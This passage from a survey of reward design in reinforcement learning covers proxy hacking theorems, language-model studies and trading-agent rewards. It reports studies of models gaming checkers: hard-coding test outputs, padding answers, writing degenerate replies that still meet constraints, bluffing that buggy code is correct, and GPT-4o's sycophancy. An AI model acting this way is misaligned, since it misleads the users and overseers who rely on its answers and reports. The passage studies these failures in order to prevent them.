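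The odds must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this. But if the set of policies is finite, as it is when only deterministic ones are allowed, other unhackable proxies always exist.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ only slightly in true reward or if no algorithm would move from one to the other. It also counts if a policy with a low proxy reward is excellent, though this is seldom dangerous. Pan and colleagues' harmless proxies are probably hackable in this sense. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't predict how often training will go wrong.

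### The two effects of better training

Greater sample efficiency makes an agent more likely to learn the task and more likely to find a flaw in its reward. Suppose ten correct two-way choices in a row lead to the intended reward, and a different sequence of 20 choices leads to a loophole with a larger reward. An agent that explores at random has these chances of finding each at least once:

| Episodes | Finds the intended reward | Finds the loophole |
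|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 61% |

Suppose a better algorithm explores as much in one episode as the old one did in ten. With a budget of 500 episodes, this raises the chance of finding the intended reward from 39 to 99 percent. With a budget of 100,000 episodes, the agent would have found the intended reward anyway, and the improvement raises the chance of finding the loophole from 9 to 61 percent. A designer who tested the reward with only 5,000 episodes would almost certainly have seen no problem.

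The experiments by Pan and colleagues give only indirect evidence of the harmful effect, because they mostly varied network size, and larger networks don't always learn from fewer samples. A direct test would train algorithms of different sample efficiency on the same flawed proxy for the same number of steps and compare the true reward each one achieves.

Some evidence also suggests that more capable systems can exploit flaws less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests and then checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, though the gap never disappeared. A strong language model can often infer from the written specification what the tests are for, while the car on the ramp had learned only from its proxy reward.

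Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises its proxy perfectly. They prove that a safe proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V, U)

bits of information about the true reward. V is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and U is roughly what the agent would achieve by perfectly optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and U. The remaining term, p, is the highest chance that a fully informed agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

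The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad says nothing about similar ones. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward.
- Which outcomes are attainable is independent of how good they are.

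Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe proxy would need an impractical amount of information, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent. But the formula gives much smaller numbers for some plausible-looking values. If V is 0.5, U is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a billion, it needs 290 megabytes. They assume that specifying each safe outcome takes terabytes, but D measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome from the rest. D would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were unimaginably rare.

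They also prove that limited optimisation can make an imperfect proxy useful. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better on average than acting without any information, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This fits the claim that training can be too strong as well as too weak. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given proxy has such a level, and it gives no way to find the level or estimate the benefit. It also covers optimisation limited by a penalty on distance from uninformed behaviour, not by the number of samples.

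Marklund and colleagues suggest correcting the proxy during training instead of setting it permanently in advance. People would judge the behaviour that the current policy produces, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the original data. However, they would have to keep providing judgements as the policy changes and recognise any loopholes it exploits.

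## Language models: reward details that matter and details that do not

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a checker scores them. A checker is a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

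Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. GRPO applies this advantage to every token of the answer, so reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces its length, language and tone. Over many groups, the effects on properties unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out, but a shortcut that correlates with higher reward becomes more common.

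A property that the reward omits can also stay unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught a Qwen model to reason in Greek by imitation and then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy. Afterward, 98.2 percent of its reasoning on Greek questions was still in Greek. In a controlled comparison, the reasoning language had made no clear difference to accuracy, so switching languages would not have earned more reward.

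### Errors that the checker accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a checker accepts some wrong answers. If the checker accepts 60 percent of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, 54 percent of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80 percent but 40 percent of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward has risen by a third while the share of correct answers has fallen to 48 percent.

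Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and p′ and q′ their rates of change. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. Accepted errors reinforce themselves because they contribute more to the update as they become more common. Learning to write correct answers can also make accepted errors more likely. For example, practice at passing visible tests may make a model better at both writing honest solutions and hard-coding the expected outputs.

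Moya and colleagues prove that incorrect answers that were accepted cannot be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Reading the answers or writing better tests may still expose them, because either adds information about correctness. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some accepted answers reversed the decline.

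### Meeting constraints without answering the question

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Given that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4. The checker accepted this answer, but language-model judges rated it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint.

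Training on such a checker makes this problem worse. In five configurations of small models, the average constraint score rose from 27 to 45 percent, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every configuration.

A good answer has to satisfy the constraints and also be a plausible response to the request itself. The checker covers only the first condition. Yoon and colleagues therefore tried adding a bonus of up to 0.1 for text that the original model considered likely given the request alone. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

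| Training reward | Constraint score | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker and bonus for likely text | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checker and bonus within limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The checker reward caused most of the fall in quality, lowering it to 2.16 and producing answers that were too short. Adding the bonus lowered quality only slightly further, but increased the length elevenfold with padding. Repeating a phrase makes the next words easy to predict, so the model learned to repeat itself. Only 18 percent of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71 percent before training.

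The version in the last row sets the limits using two answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer gets the bonus if its likelihood lies between theirs. An answer below that range gets only the checker's reward, and an answer above the range gets nothing. Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16, and without the upper limit it fell to 3.51.

The size of this bonus mattered much less than its form. Yoon and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1, and quality stayed near its original level. This may be because GRPO scales rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If all answers in a group meet every constraint and half of them get the bonus, the advantages are about +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.001 or 0.1.

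A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, was a poor substitute. When the penalty was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the constraint score was only 23.0 percent, so training achieved almost nothing.

### When bluffing pays

When a model reviewing code calls a program buggy, it can give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker can confirm the failure. But no set of tests can fully confirm a claim that a program is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked when rewarding claims of correctness teaches a model to bluff, that is, to call buggy programs correct.

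Suppose the reward is b for saying "correct" and r for a working counterexample, and that the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

(n − k)/n × (b − pr).

Training on any group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours bluffing when pr/b is below 1 and honesty when it is above 1. With p at 0.77, the switch comes when the reward for a counterexample is 1.30 times the reward for a bluff. This threshold applies when GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that also dividing by the standard deviation would move the switch to equal rewards for one of their models, so a detail of the algorithm can matter as much as the reward.

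They tested this mainly on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given rules. The reward paid for the claim that it follows even without a proof, while the opposite claim needed evidence that a program could check. A run counts as honest here if the model correctly gave the opposite verdict on at least 60 percent of the puzzles that called for it. A three-billion-parameter model with p at 0.77 had these results:

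| Pay for a valid attempt relative to a bluff | pr/b at the start | Runs that ended honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.80 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.21 | 0.93 | 1 of 2 |
| 1.23 | 0.95 | 4 of 4 |
| 1.39 | 1.07 | 2 of 2 |

Honesty persisted slightly below the predicted threshold because the model improved during training. At a starting ratio of 0.95, bluffing initially earned more reward, and honest answers became rarer. But the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so p rose to about 0.87 and the ratio to about 1.07 before the attempts disappeared.

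To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, regardless of quality. The average reward at the start was the same. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed into bluffing, the opposite of what happened with the checker.

A model of this race between improvement and bluffing, fitted to runs at other ratios, gave a run at 0.93 a 15 to 59 percent chance of staying honest. The two runs at 0.93, which differed only in their seed, looked alike for the first 30 steps but ended differently. Before the runs on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers recorded a predicted chance of 4 to 13 percent per run, and none of the three runs recovered fully. These results support the model, but five runs are too few to test its percentages closely.

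Above the threshold, honesty can fall before it rises. Training on correct programs teaches the model to say "correct", and this carries over to buggy ones. Honesty then increases roughly when pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of this carry-over. κ shrinks as the model's answers on the correct programs settle. With pr/b at 1.25, a coding model identified 26 percent of buggy programs after ten steps. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, it identified 92 percent, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy.

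Rewarding counterexamples too heavily causes a similar error. The theory predicted that above a reward ratio of about 2.2, two coding models would start to call correct programs buggy. After 100 steps, they still recognised 79 and 78 percent of correct programs at a ratio of 2, but only 45 and 52 percent at a ratio of 3. Both models' results matched the prediction, though each comes from a single run.

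The same calculation applies to abstention. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering has a positive expected reward when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or λ < p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, the limit is about 2.3. Above it, the best fixed response is to abstain on every problem, including those the model could solve. A small model kept answering grade-school maths problems when the penalty was about 2.9 and stopped when it was about 9. Improvement during training may explain why it kept answering above the limit, but there was no lottery run to test this.

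A model that has collapsed into bluffing may still be able to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. In ten collapsed models, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92 to 99 percent of pairs.

Earlier training also affects the result. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on the harder puzzles with a reward given only for valid evidence, then switched to the reward with a ratio of 0.92. The model stayed at least 67 percent honest in all three runs. Models trained on the second reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and ended at 20 to 47 percent.

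### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) says that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

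Adding a reward signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.2 more than a flattering one from the primary reward but 0.5 less from user ratings. If the total is the primary reward plus w times the user rating, the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4.

OpenAI published no weights and no comparison with the signal removed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials had looked positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy.

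### Exact answers and partial credit

In other studies, the effect of the reward is harder to distinguish from chance. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards: 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. These are the best exact-match scores within the first 180 training steps, averaged over seven benchmarks:

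| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Partial credit | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Partial credit with minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Training with any of the three rewards raised the score far above the untrained model's 9.2 percent. Exact match came last with every seed, even though it directly rewards what the score measures. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 27. Which of the two partial-credit rewards did better depended on the seed, and their scores never differed by more than about one percentage point.

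Exact match may have done worse because the rewards within a group often didn't vary. Early in training, about 4.5 percent of answers matched exactly. If every question were equally hard, all five answers in a group would fail 79 percent of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often all five answers failed.

The agent trained on exact match also failed to finish more often. On questions that require several facts, it left 22.8 percent of its attempts unfinished, compared with 12.7 percent for partial credit and 5.0 percent for partial credit with a minimum. When it finished, it was at least as accurate as the others. Under exact match, a complete but wrong answer earns the same as no answer, so there is less reward for finishing.

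Longer training weakens the result. When training with seed 44 continued to about 310 steps, the exact-match agent's score rose from 24.9 to 31.8 percent, above partial credit with a minimum (30.9 percent) but below plain partial credit (35.2 percent). The main problem with exact match may therefore be that agents learn from it slowly. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates all the scores.

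Earlier studies of larger models disagree about whether partial credit or exact match is the better reward. One study of a seven-billion-parameter model found partial credit better. Another, of models with at least three billion parameters, found exact match better because agents trained on plain partial credit stopped giving final answers. That didn't happen in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, and the cause remains unknown.

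### Weights that barely change the score

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, trained a model to turn images into drawing code. Their reward gave a weight of 0.3 to matching the image's pixels, 0.5 to matching its content as judged by an image-recognition network, and 0.2 to keeping the code short. They tried other weights and measured the content score, where 1 is a perfect match, after 100 training steps:

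| Weights for pixels, content and short code | Content score | Code length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 (original) | 0.854 | 364 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.857 | 367 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.841 | 357 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.844 | 344 |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.852 | 347 |

A drawing that matches the pixels usually matches the content too, so changing the balance between these terms has little effect on which drawings earn the most reward. The content score is also one of the reward's terms. An earlier training stage, in which the model imitated examples of corrected drawings, mattered far more than the balance. Leaving it out lowered the final score from 0.887 to 0.789.

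Removing the length term also had little effect on the results after 100 steps, with a content score of 0.850 and code 394 tokens long. It had a much larger effect on the length of responses during training. Without the term, the responses Liu and colleagues recorded exceeded 6,000 tokens early on and then settled at about 1,500, compared with about 800 with the term. These response lengths are not directly comparable with the code lengths in the table.

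*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that use external tools, found that longer reasoning was not inherently better and that rewarding length could lower performance.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a surprising case of weak sensitivity. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers raised its score on a set of maths problems by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding it at random raised the score by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

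Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the training algorithm can still favour some answers over others. Like PPO, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by about 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes for unlikely tokens, so whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common.

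Before it was trained with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math already wrote out computer code in 65 percent of its responses as part of its reasoning, which was useful even though it could not run the code. The training raised this frequency to more than 90 percent. Some other models had no similar behavior for the training to amplify.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation. Qwen2.5 appears to have seen many of the test problems before, since it could often complete them from a partial statement. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, because amplifying a model's usual behaviour could also help it recall memorised answers.

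Random rewards don't help with every skill, even in a Qwen model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek model to put its answer in the requested format, and used a random reward as a control. The real reward cut format failures from 24 to 2.5 percent, while the random reward made no difference. Without this control, it would be unclear how much of the improvement came from the content of the reward.

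### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

The size of a reward change is a poor predictor of its effect. A bonus of at most 0.1 turned short answers into long, repetitive ones because it rewarded repetition. Larger changes to the drawing weights had almost no effect, since the new weights still rewarded much the same drawings.

The starting model matters because it determines which behaviours training can reinforce. A bluffing reward that is safe for a model with a 77 percent success rate can be unsafe for one with a 66 percent rate. If the bluffing reward b is 1 and the success reward r is 1.4, the average reward for an honest attempt is 1.08 for the first model, which is more than the reward for bluffing, but 0.92 for the second, which is less. Exact-match rewards likewise work only if the model sometimes gets the exact answer.

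Early results can be misleading. The coding model that at first bluffed on most buggy programs was recovering when training ended, and the search agent rewarded for exact matches improved late in training.

Finally, a change in behavior is visible only if the score measures it. Constraint scores rose as answers became useless, and the drawing score barely reflected the extra code. Training reward is no more reliable. In the search study, partial credit with a minimum produced the highest training reward with seed 44 but the fewest exact matches during training, because it also rewarded well-formatted wrong answers.

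### Reward effects and seed effects

Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how large the effect of chance can be. They trained the same Qwen model three times by imitation, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Answers not in the requested format | Typical share of Greek in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% |

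The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than the effect of any single change to the data or training method that the researchers had tested. They had to withdraw five conclusions they had already drawn from such differences. They estimate that confirming a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per setting, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. This was imitation training, so the figures do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

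In the search study, exact match trailed the other two rewards by about 3.5 points on average, but runs with the same reward differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points across seeds. The consistent ranking is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap. The instruction-following and drawing studies do not report how much their results vary between training seeds. Quality dropped in all five instruction-following configurations, which is unlikely to be chance, but differences of 0.01 between weights in the drawing study could be.

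Chance affects some measures more than others. The seed that lowered the Greek model's accuracy did not change its reasoning language. Even the format failures, which varied from 3 to 41 percent, would not have shown up in a score that accepted answers in any format. A few runs can therefore be enough to establish that a reward changed the language or length of a model's answers, but they are far too few to show that it made the model two points more accurate.

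## Trading: how profit, risk and cost terms change the learned strategy

The obvious task metric for a trading agent is the money it makes, but investors also care about risk, and every trade costs money. Researchers therefore add risk and cost terms to the reward, and each combination can lead to a different strategy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2023) uses a typical set-up. The agent divides its money between the 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 and cash. Its state consists of its current holdings, the last 60 days of returns on each index and three measures of market volatility. Its action is a set of portfolio weights that add up to 1, and the agent can't borrow or bet on falling prices. After each action, the environment moves to the next day's historical prices, revalues the portfolio and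 gives the agent a reward. Trades don't affect prices and cost nothing to make.

### Profit and log return

The simplest reward is raw profit, the change in the portfolio's value. Its scale depends on the portfolio's size, so a 1 percent gain earns twice the reward once the portfolio has doubled. Dividing the profit by the portfolio's previous value gives the simple return, which avoids this. Both rewards encourage the agent to put everything into the asset with the highest expected gain, however risky it is.

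The log return is the logarithm of the new value divided by the old one. Log returns add up over time, so without discounting the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, which makes it more cautious than an agent that maximises profit. Suppose an asset is equally likely to rise by 50 percent or fall by 40 percent. Its average return is 5 percent, so an agent that maximises profit invests everything. But investing everything gives an average log return of −0.053, which is worse than investing nothing, and an agent that maximises log return invests 25 percent. For the small price moves of an ordinary day, a return of R has a log return close to R − R²/2, so the penalty on risk is weak.

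### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The effect of one day's return depends on all the others, so the ratio is not a sum of daily scores. After gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 percent, the ratio is about 12 if the risk-free rate is zero. A further gain of 3 percent lowers it to less than 2. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that an algorithm can still optimise such a ratio by tracking several running statistics of the rewards instead of one discounted sum.

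A more common solution is the differential Sharpe ratio, which scores each return by how much it raises a moving estimate of the Sharpe ratio. The environment keeps a moving average A of the returns and a moving average B of their squares. After each return R, it adds η(R − A) to A and η(R² − B) to B. Using the averages from before this update, the reward is

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

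The formula is easier to read with σ = √(B − A²) for the moving standard deviation, S = A/σ for the moving Sharpe ratio, and z = (R − A)/σ for the number of standard deviations by which the return beats the average. It then becomes

D = z − ½S(z² − 1).

The first term rewards above-average returns. While S is positive, the second term penalises unusually large moves in either direction. If A is 0.05 percent and σ is 1 percent, the reward is 0.95 for a gain of 1 percent and -1.05 for a loss of 1 percent. A gain of 10 percent yields a reward of only 7.5, and beyond about 20 percent, the reward falls as the gain grows. The formula therefore encourages steady profits. But after a losing spell, S is negative and the second term becomes a bonus for large moves, so the same formula can encourage risk.

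η sets the length of the averaging window, which is roughly 1/η returns. Sood and colleagues set η to about 1/252, for a window of one year of trading days. With η at 1/20, the window is about a month, so σ falls quickly when the market is calm, and the next loss is penalized more. At a σ of 0.5 percent, the penalty for a 1 percent loss is about 2.3 instead of 1.05. A longer window gives a steadier reward but responds more slowly to market changes.

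The window also creates two difficulties for learning. First, both averages start at zero in this study, so the denominator is tiny at first. When the first two returns are both 1 percent, the reward for the second is about 8, compared with 0.95 once the averages have settled. Second, the reward depends on about a year of the portfolio's returns, but the state contains only 60 days of index returns, so the same action in the same state can produce different rewards.

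### Drawdown penalties

Drawdown is how far the portfolio has fallen from its highest value so far. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) subtract a multiple of the squared daily increase in drawdown from the differential Sharpe ratio. If the portfolio goes from 2 to 5 percent below its peak in one day, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009 times that multiple. If the same fall is spread evenly over three days, the total penalty is a third as large. The penalty therefore discourages sudden losses more than slow ones.

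Another drawdown reward, which Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, tested as a baseline, multiplies a return term by a drawdown term:

k/(1 + e^(−r)) × (e^α − e^d).

Here r is the return, d is the drawdown, α is the drawdown the designer will tolerate, and k is a constant. If α is 20 percent, reducing the drawdown from 10 to 9 percent raises the reward by 9.5 percent, while raising the return from 0 to 1 percent raises it by only 0.5 percent. An agent trained on this reward has a much stronger incentive to avoid losses than to seek gains. Once the drawdown exceeds α, the second factor is negative, so a higher return lowers the reward.

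### How cost and risk set the size of a position

A cost term charges the agent for changing its holdings, usually a fixed share of the amount it trades. This encourages the agent to trade only when the expected gain is larger than the cost.

Suppose an agent has no position in an asset and chooses a position x between 0 and 1 to hold for one period. The expected gain μ is 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), the standard deviation σ is 1 percent, and buying costs c per unit. If the reward is profit minus cost, its expected value is x(μ − c). This is linear in x, so the best position is 1 if c is below 5 basis points and 0 if it is above.

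Now subtract a risk penalty of (λ/2)σ²x². The expected reward is highest where its derivative is zero:

μ − c − λσ²x = 0, so x = (μ − c)/(λσ²).

With λ at 5, the denominator is 5 basis points, and the best position falls smoothly as the cost rises:

| Cost in basis points | Best position, profit minus cost | Best position with risk penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
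| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4.9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in the middle column is one of the sudden policy switches described earlier. λ determines how well the penalty smooths it. With λ at 1, which is roughly as cautious as log return, the position stays at 1 until the cost reaches 4 basis points, then falls to 0 over the last basis point.

The best action also depends on what the agent already owns. If it starts with a full position and must pay c to sell, it has no reason to sell at any value of c in the table. The state therefore has to include the current position.

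Trading costs can also hinder learning. Karzanov and colleagues found that charging the full cost from the start often led to agents that never changed their allocation or that did poorly on new data. An untrained agent trades almost at random, so the costs can obscure the reward for good choices. They therefore raised the cost gradually over the first 100 episodes, up to 0.25 percent of the amount traded.

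### An 11-part reward for currency trading

Practical trading rewards can have many more terms. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, combines 11:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Profit after costs | 1.00 |
| Bonus for holding a profitable position | 0.03 |
| Penalty for volatile returns | 0.01 |
| Penalty for drawdown | 0.05 |
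| Penalty for trading costs | 0.10 |
| Penalty for frequent trading | 0.02 |
| Penalty for adding to a winning position | 0.05 |
| Penalty for adding to a losing position | 0.12 |
| Penalty for using much of the available credit | 0.05 |
| Penalty for forced liquidation | 2.00 |
| Penalty for attempting an invalid action | 0.10 |

The weights don't show how much each term matters, because the terms differ in size and some rarely apply. Some terms also overlap, as when trading costs lower the reward once through profit and again through a separate penalty. Saidd clips the total reward to between −1 and 1, so any part of a liquidation penalty that would take the total below −1 has no effect.

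Saidd trained Double DQN (DDQN) for a million steps on hourly euro–dollar prices from 2022 to 2024. Seven versions of the reward ranged from profit alone (r1) to all 11 terms (r7), with more terms switched on at each stage:

| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest drawdown | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 0.412 | 27.8% | 10.5% | 1,593 |
| r2 | 0.237 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 1,742 |
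| r3 | 0.638 | 41.2% | 5.4% | 1,489 |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.2% | 5.7% | 1,344 |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.7% | 4.1% | 1,350 |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.6% | 7.7% | 1,200 |
| r7 (all terms) | 0.765 | 57.1% | 2.3% | 1,157 |

Adding terms made the results worse, then better, then worse, then better, so the effect of a term seems to depend on which others are present. However, Saidd used a single seed, so chance could have produced some of these changes. Saidd also lists the active terms only for r1 and r7, so readers can't tell from the table which term caused which change.

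All the results come from the data the agents trained on, so they show that the agents behaved differently but not that any of them had found a profitable strategy. The agent trained on all 11 terms made twice as much profit as the one trained on profit alone, on the same prices. If we ignore discounting and clipping, the profit-only agent therefore can't have found the best policy for its own reward. Either the extra terms or luck helped the algorithm find a better one.

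Not every penalty reduced the behaviour it targeted. The penalty for adding to losing positions was more than twice as large as the one for adding to winning positions, yet the agent with the full reward added to losing positions more than the profit-only agent did (average depth 0.169 versus 0.121).

Other parts of the setup mattered as much as the reward. With all 11 reward terms, plain DQN returned 24.6 percent, less than Double DQN earned with profit alone. Reducing the agent's choices from ten actions to three lowered the return to 33.2 percent but raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.433.

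*MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) found much less sensitivity in options trading. Its agent decides when to close positions that profit if the S&P 500 stays fairly still. The researchers trained the agent with four versions of the reward, using five seeds each, and tested it on unseen data. Average returns were between 34.3 and 36.8 percent, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.7 points within each version. Removing a penalty for extreme losses increased the largest drawdown only from 4.00 to 4.16 percent. One likely reason for the small differences is that supervised learning gave the agent a reasonable policy before reinforcement learning began.

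### Regret, Sharpe and drawdown rewards compared

Karzanov and colleagues tried to improve on a standard portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Their agent, trained with PPO, could mix this portfolio with one made up only of shares and another made up only of government bonds. Their main reward measures regret, the return that the agent misses by not following a benchmark allocation computed with knowledge of future prices. The benchmark has the best Sharpe ratio after a charge for trading. The reward is

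−(average return of the benchmark − average return of the agent's allocation),

with both averages taken over the next 14 business days. Suppose shares gain 0.10 percent a day over that period and bonds gain 0.02 percent. If the benchmark holds only shares and the agent holds half of each, the reward is −(0.10 − 0.06) = −0.04 percent. The environment can compute this during training because it replays historical prices. During testing, the agent sees only past data.

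The researchers trained 20 agents per period and averaged their results. These are the annual returns in the test periods, with the largest drawdowns in brackets:

| Test period | 60/40 portfolio | Differential Sharpe | Drawdown reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 5.6% (12.2%) | 5.3% (10.4%) | 4.1% (7.3%) | 6.4% (10.8%) |
| 2020–2021 | 10.5% (21.6%) | 9.3% (17.8%) | 7.2% (13.4%) | 12.8% (26.6%) |
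| 2022–2023 | −2.6% (22.5%) | −2.4% (21.5%) | −3.8% (22.4%) | −0.7% (20.5%) |

The regret reward led to the highest return in every period. The drawdown reward led to the smallest drawdowns in the first two periods and the lowest returns in all three, as its formula suggests. The differential Sharpe ratio led to slightly smaller drawdowns than the 60/40 portfolio and similar or slightly lower returns.

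The regret agents' large drawdown in 2020–2021 may also come from the formula. The agent's current choice doesn't affect the current benchmark. If the benchmark held half bonds to reduce risk, an agent with only shares would earn +0.04 percent in the example above. The agent's immediate incentive is therefore to seek the highest average return, even though the benchmark accounts for risk.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the regret agents trained with the gradual cost schedule while the other two rewards did not explicitly include trading costs. In a separate test, also averaged over 20 runs, agents rewarded only for the portfolio's return did well on the training data but found no profitable strategy for new data. Averaging over 14 days may have made the regret reward less noisy. Training 20 agents shows how much results vary by chance between training runs,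 but all 20 used the same three stretches of market history.

### Flat and realistic trading costs

Many simulators charge a flat 10 basis points on every trade. Abbade and Costa compared this with a model based on work by Almgren and Chriss, in which large orders move the price against the trader. In this second model, the cost per dollar traded starts at 5 basis points and rises with the asset's volatility and the order's share of the day's trading volume. Doubling an order doubles the flat charge but quadruples the cost of moving the price. Like the risk penalty in the position example, the second model therefore favours smaller trades over an all-or-nothing choice.

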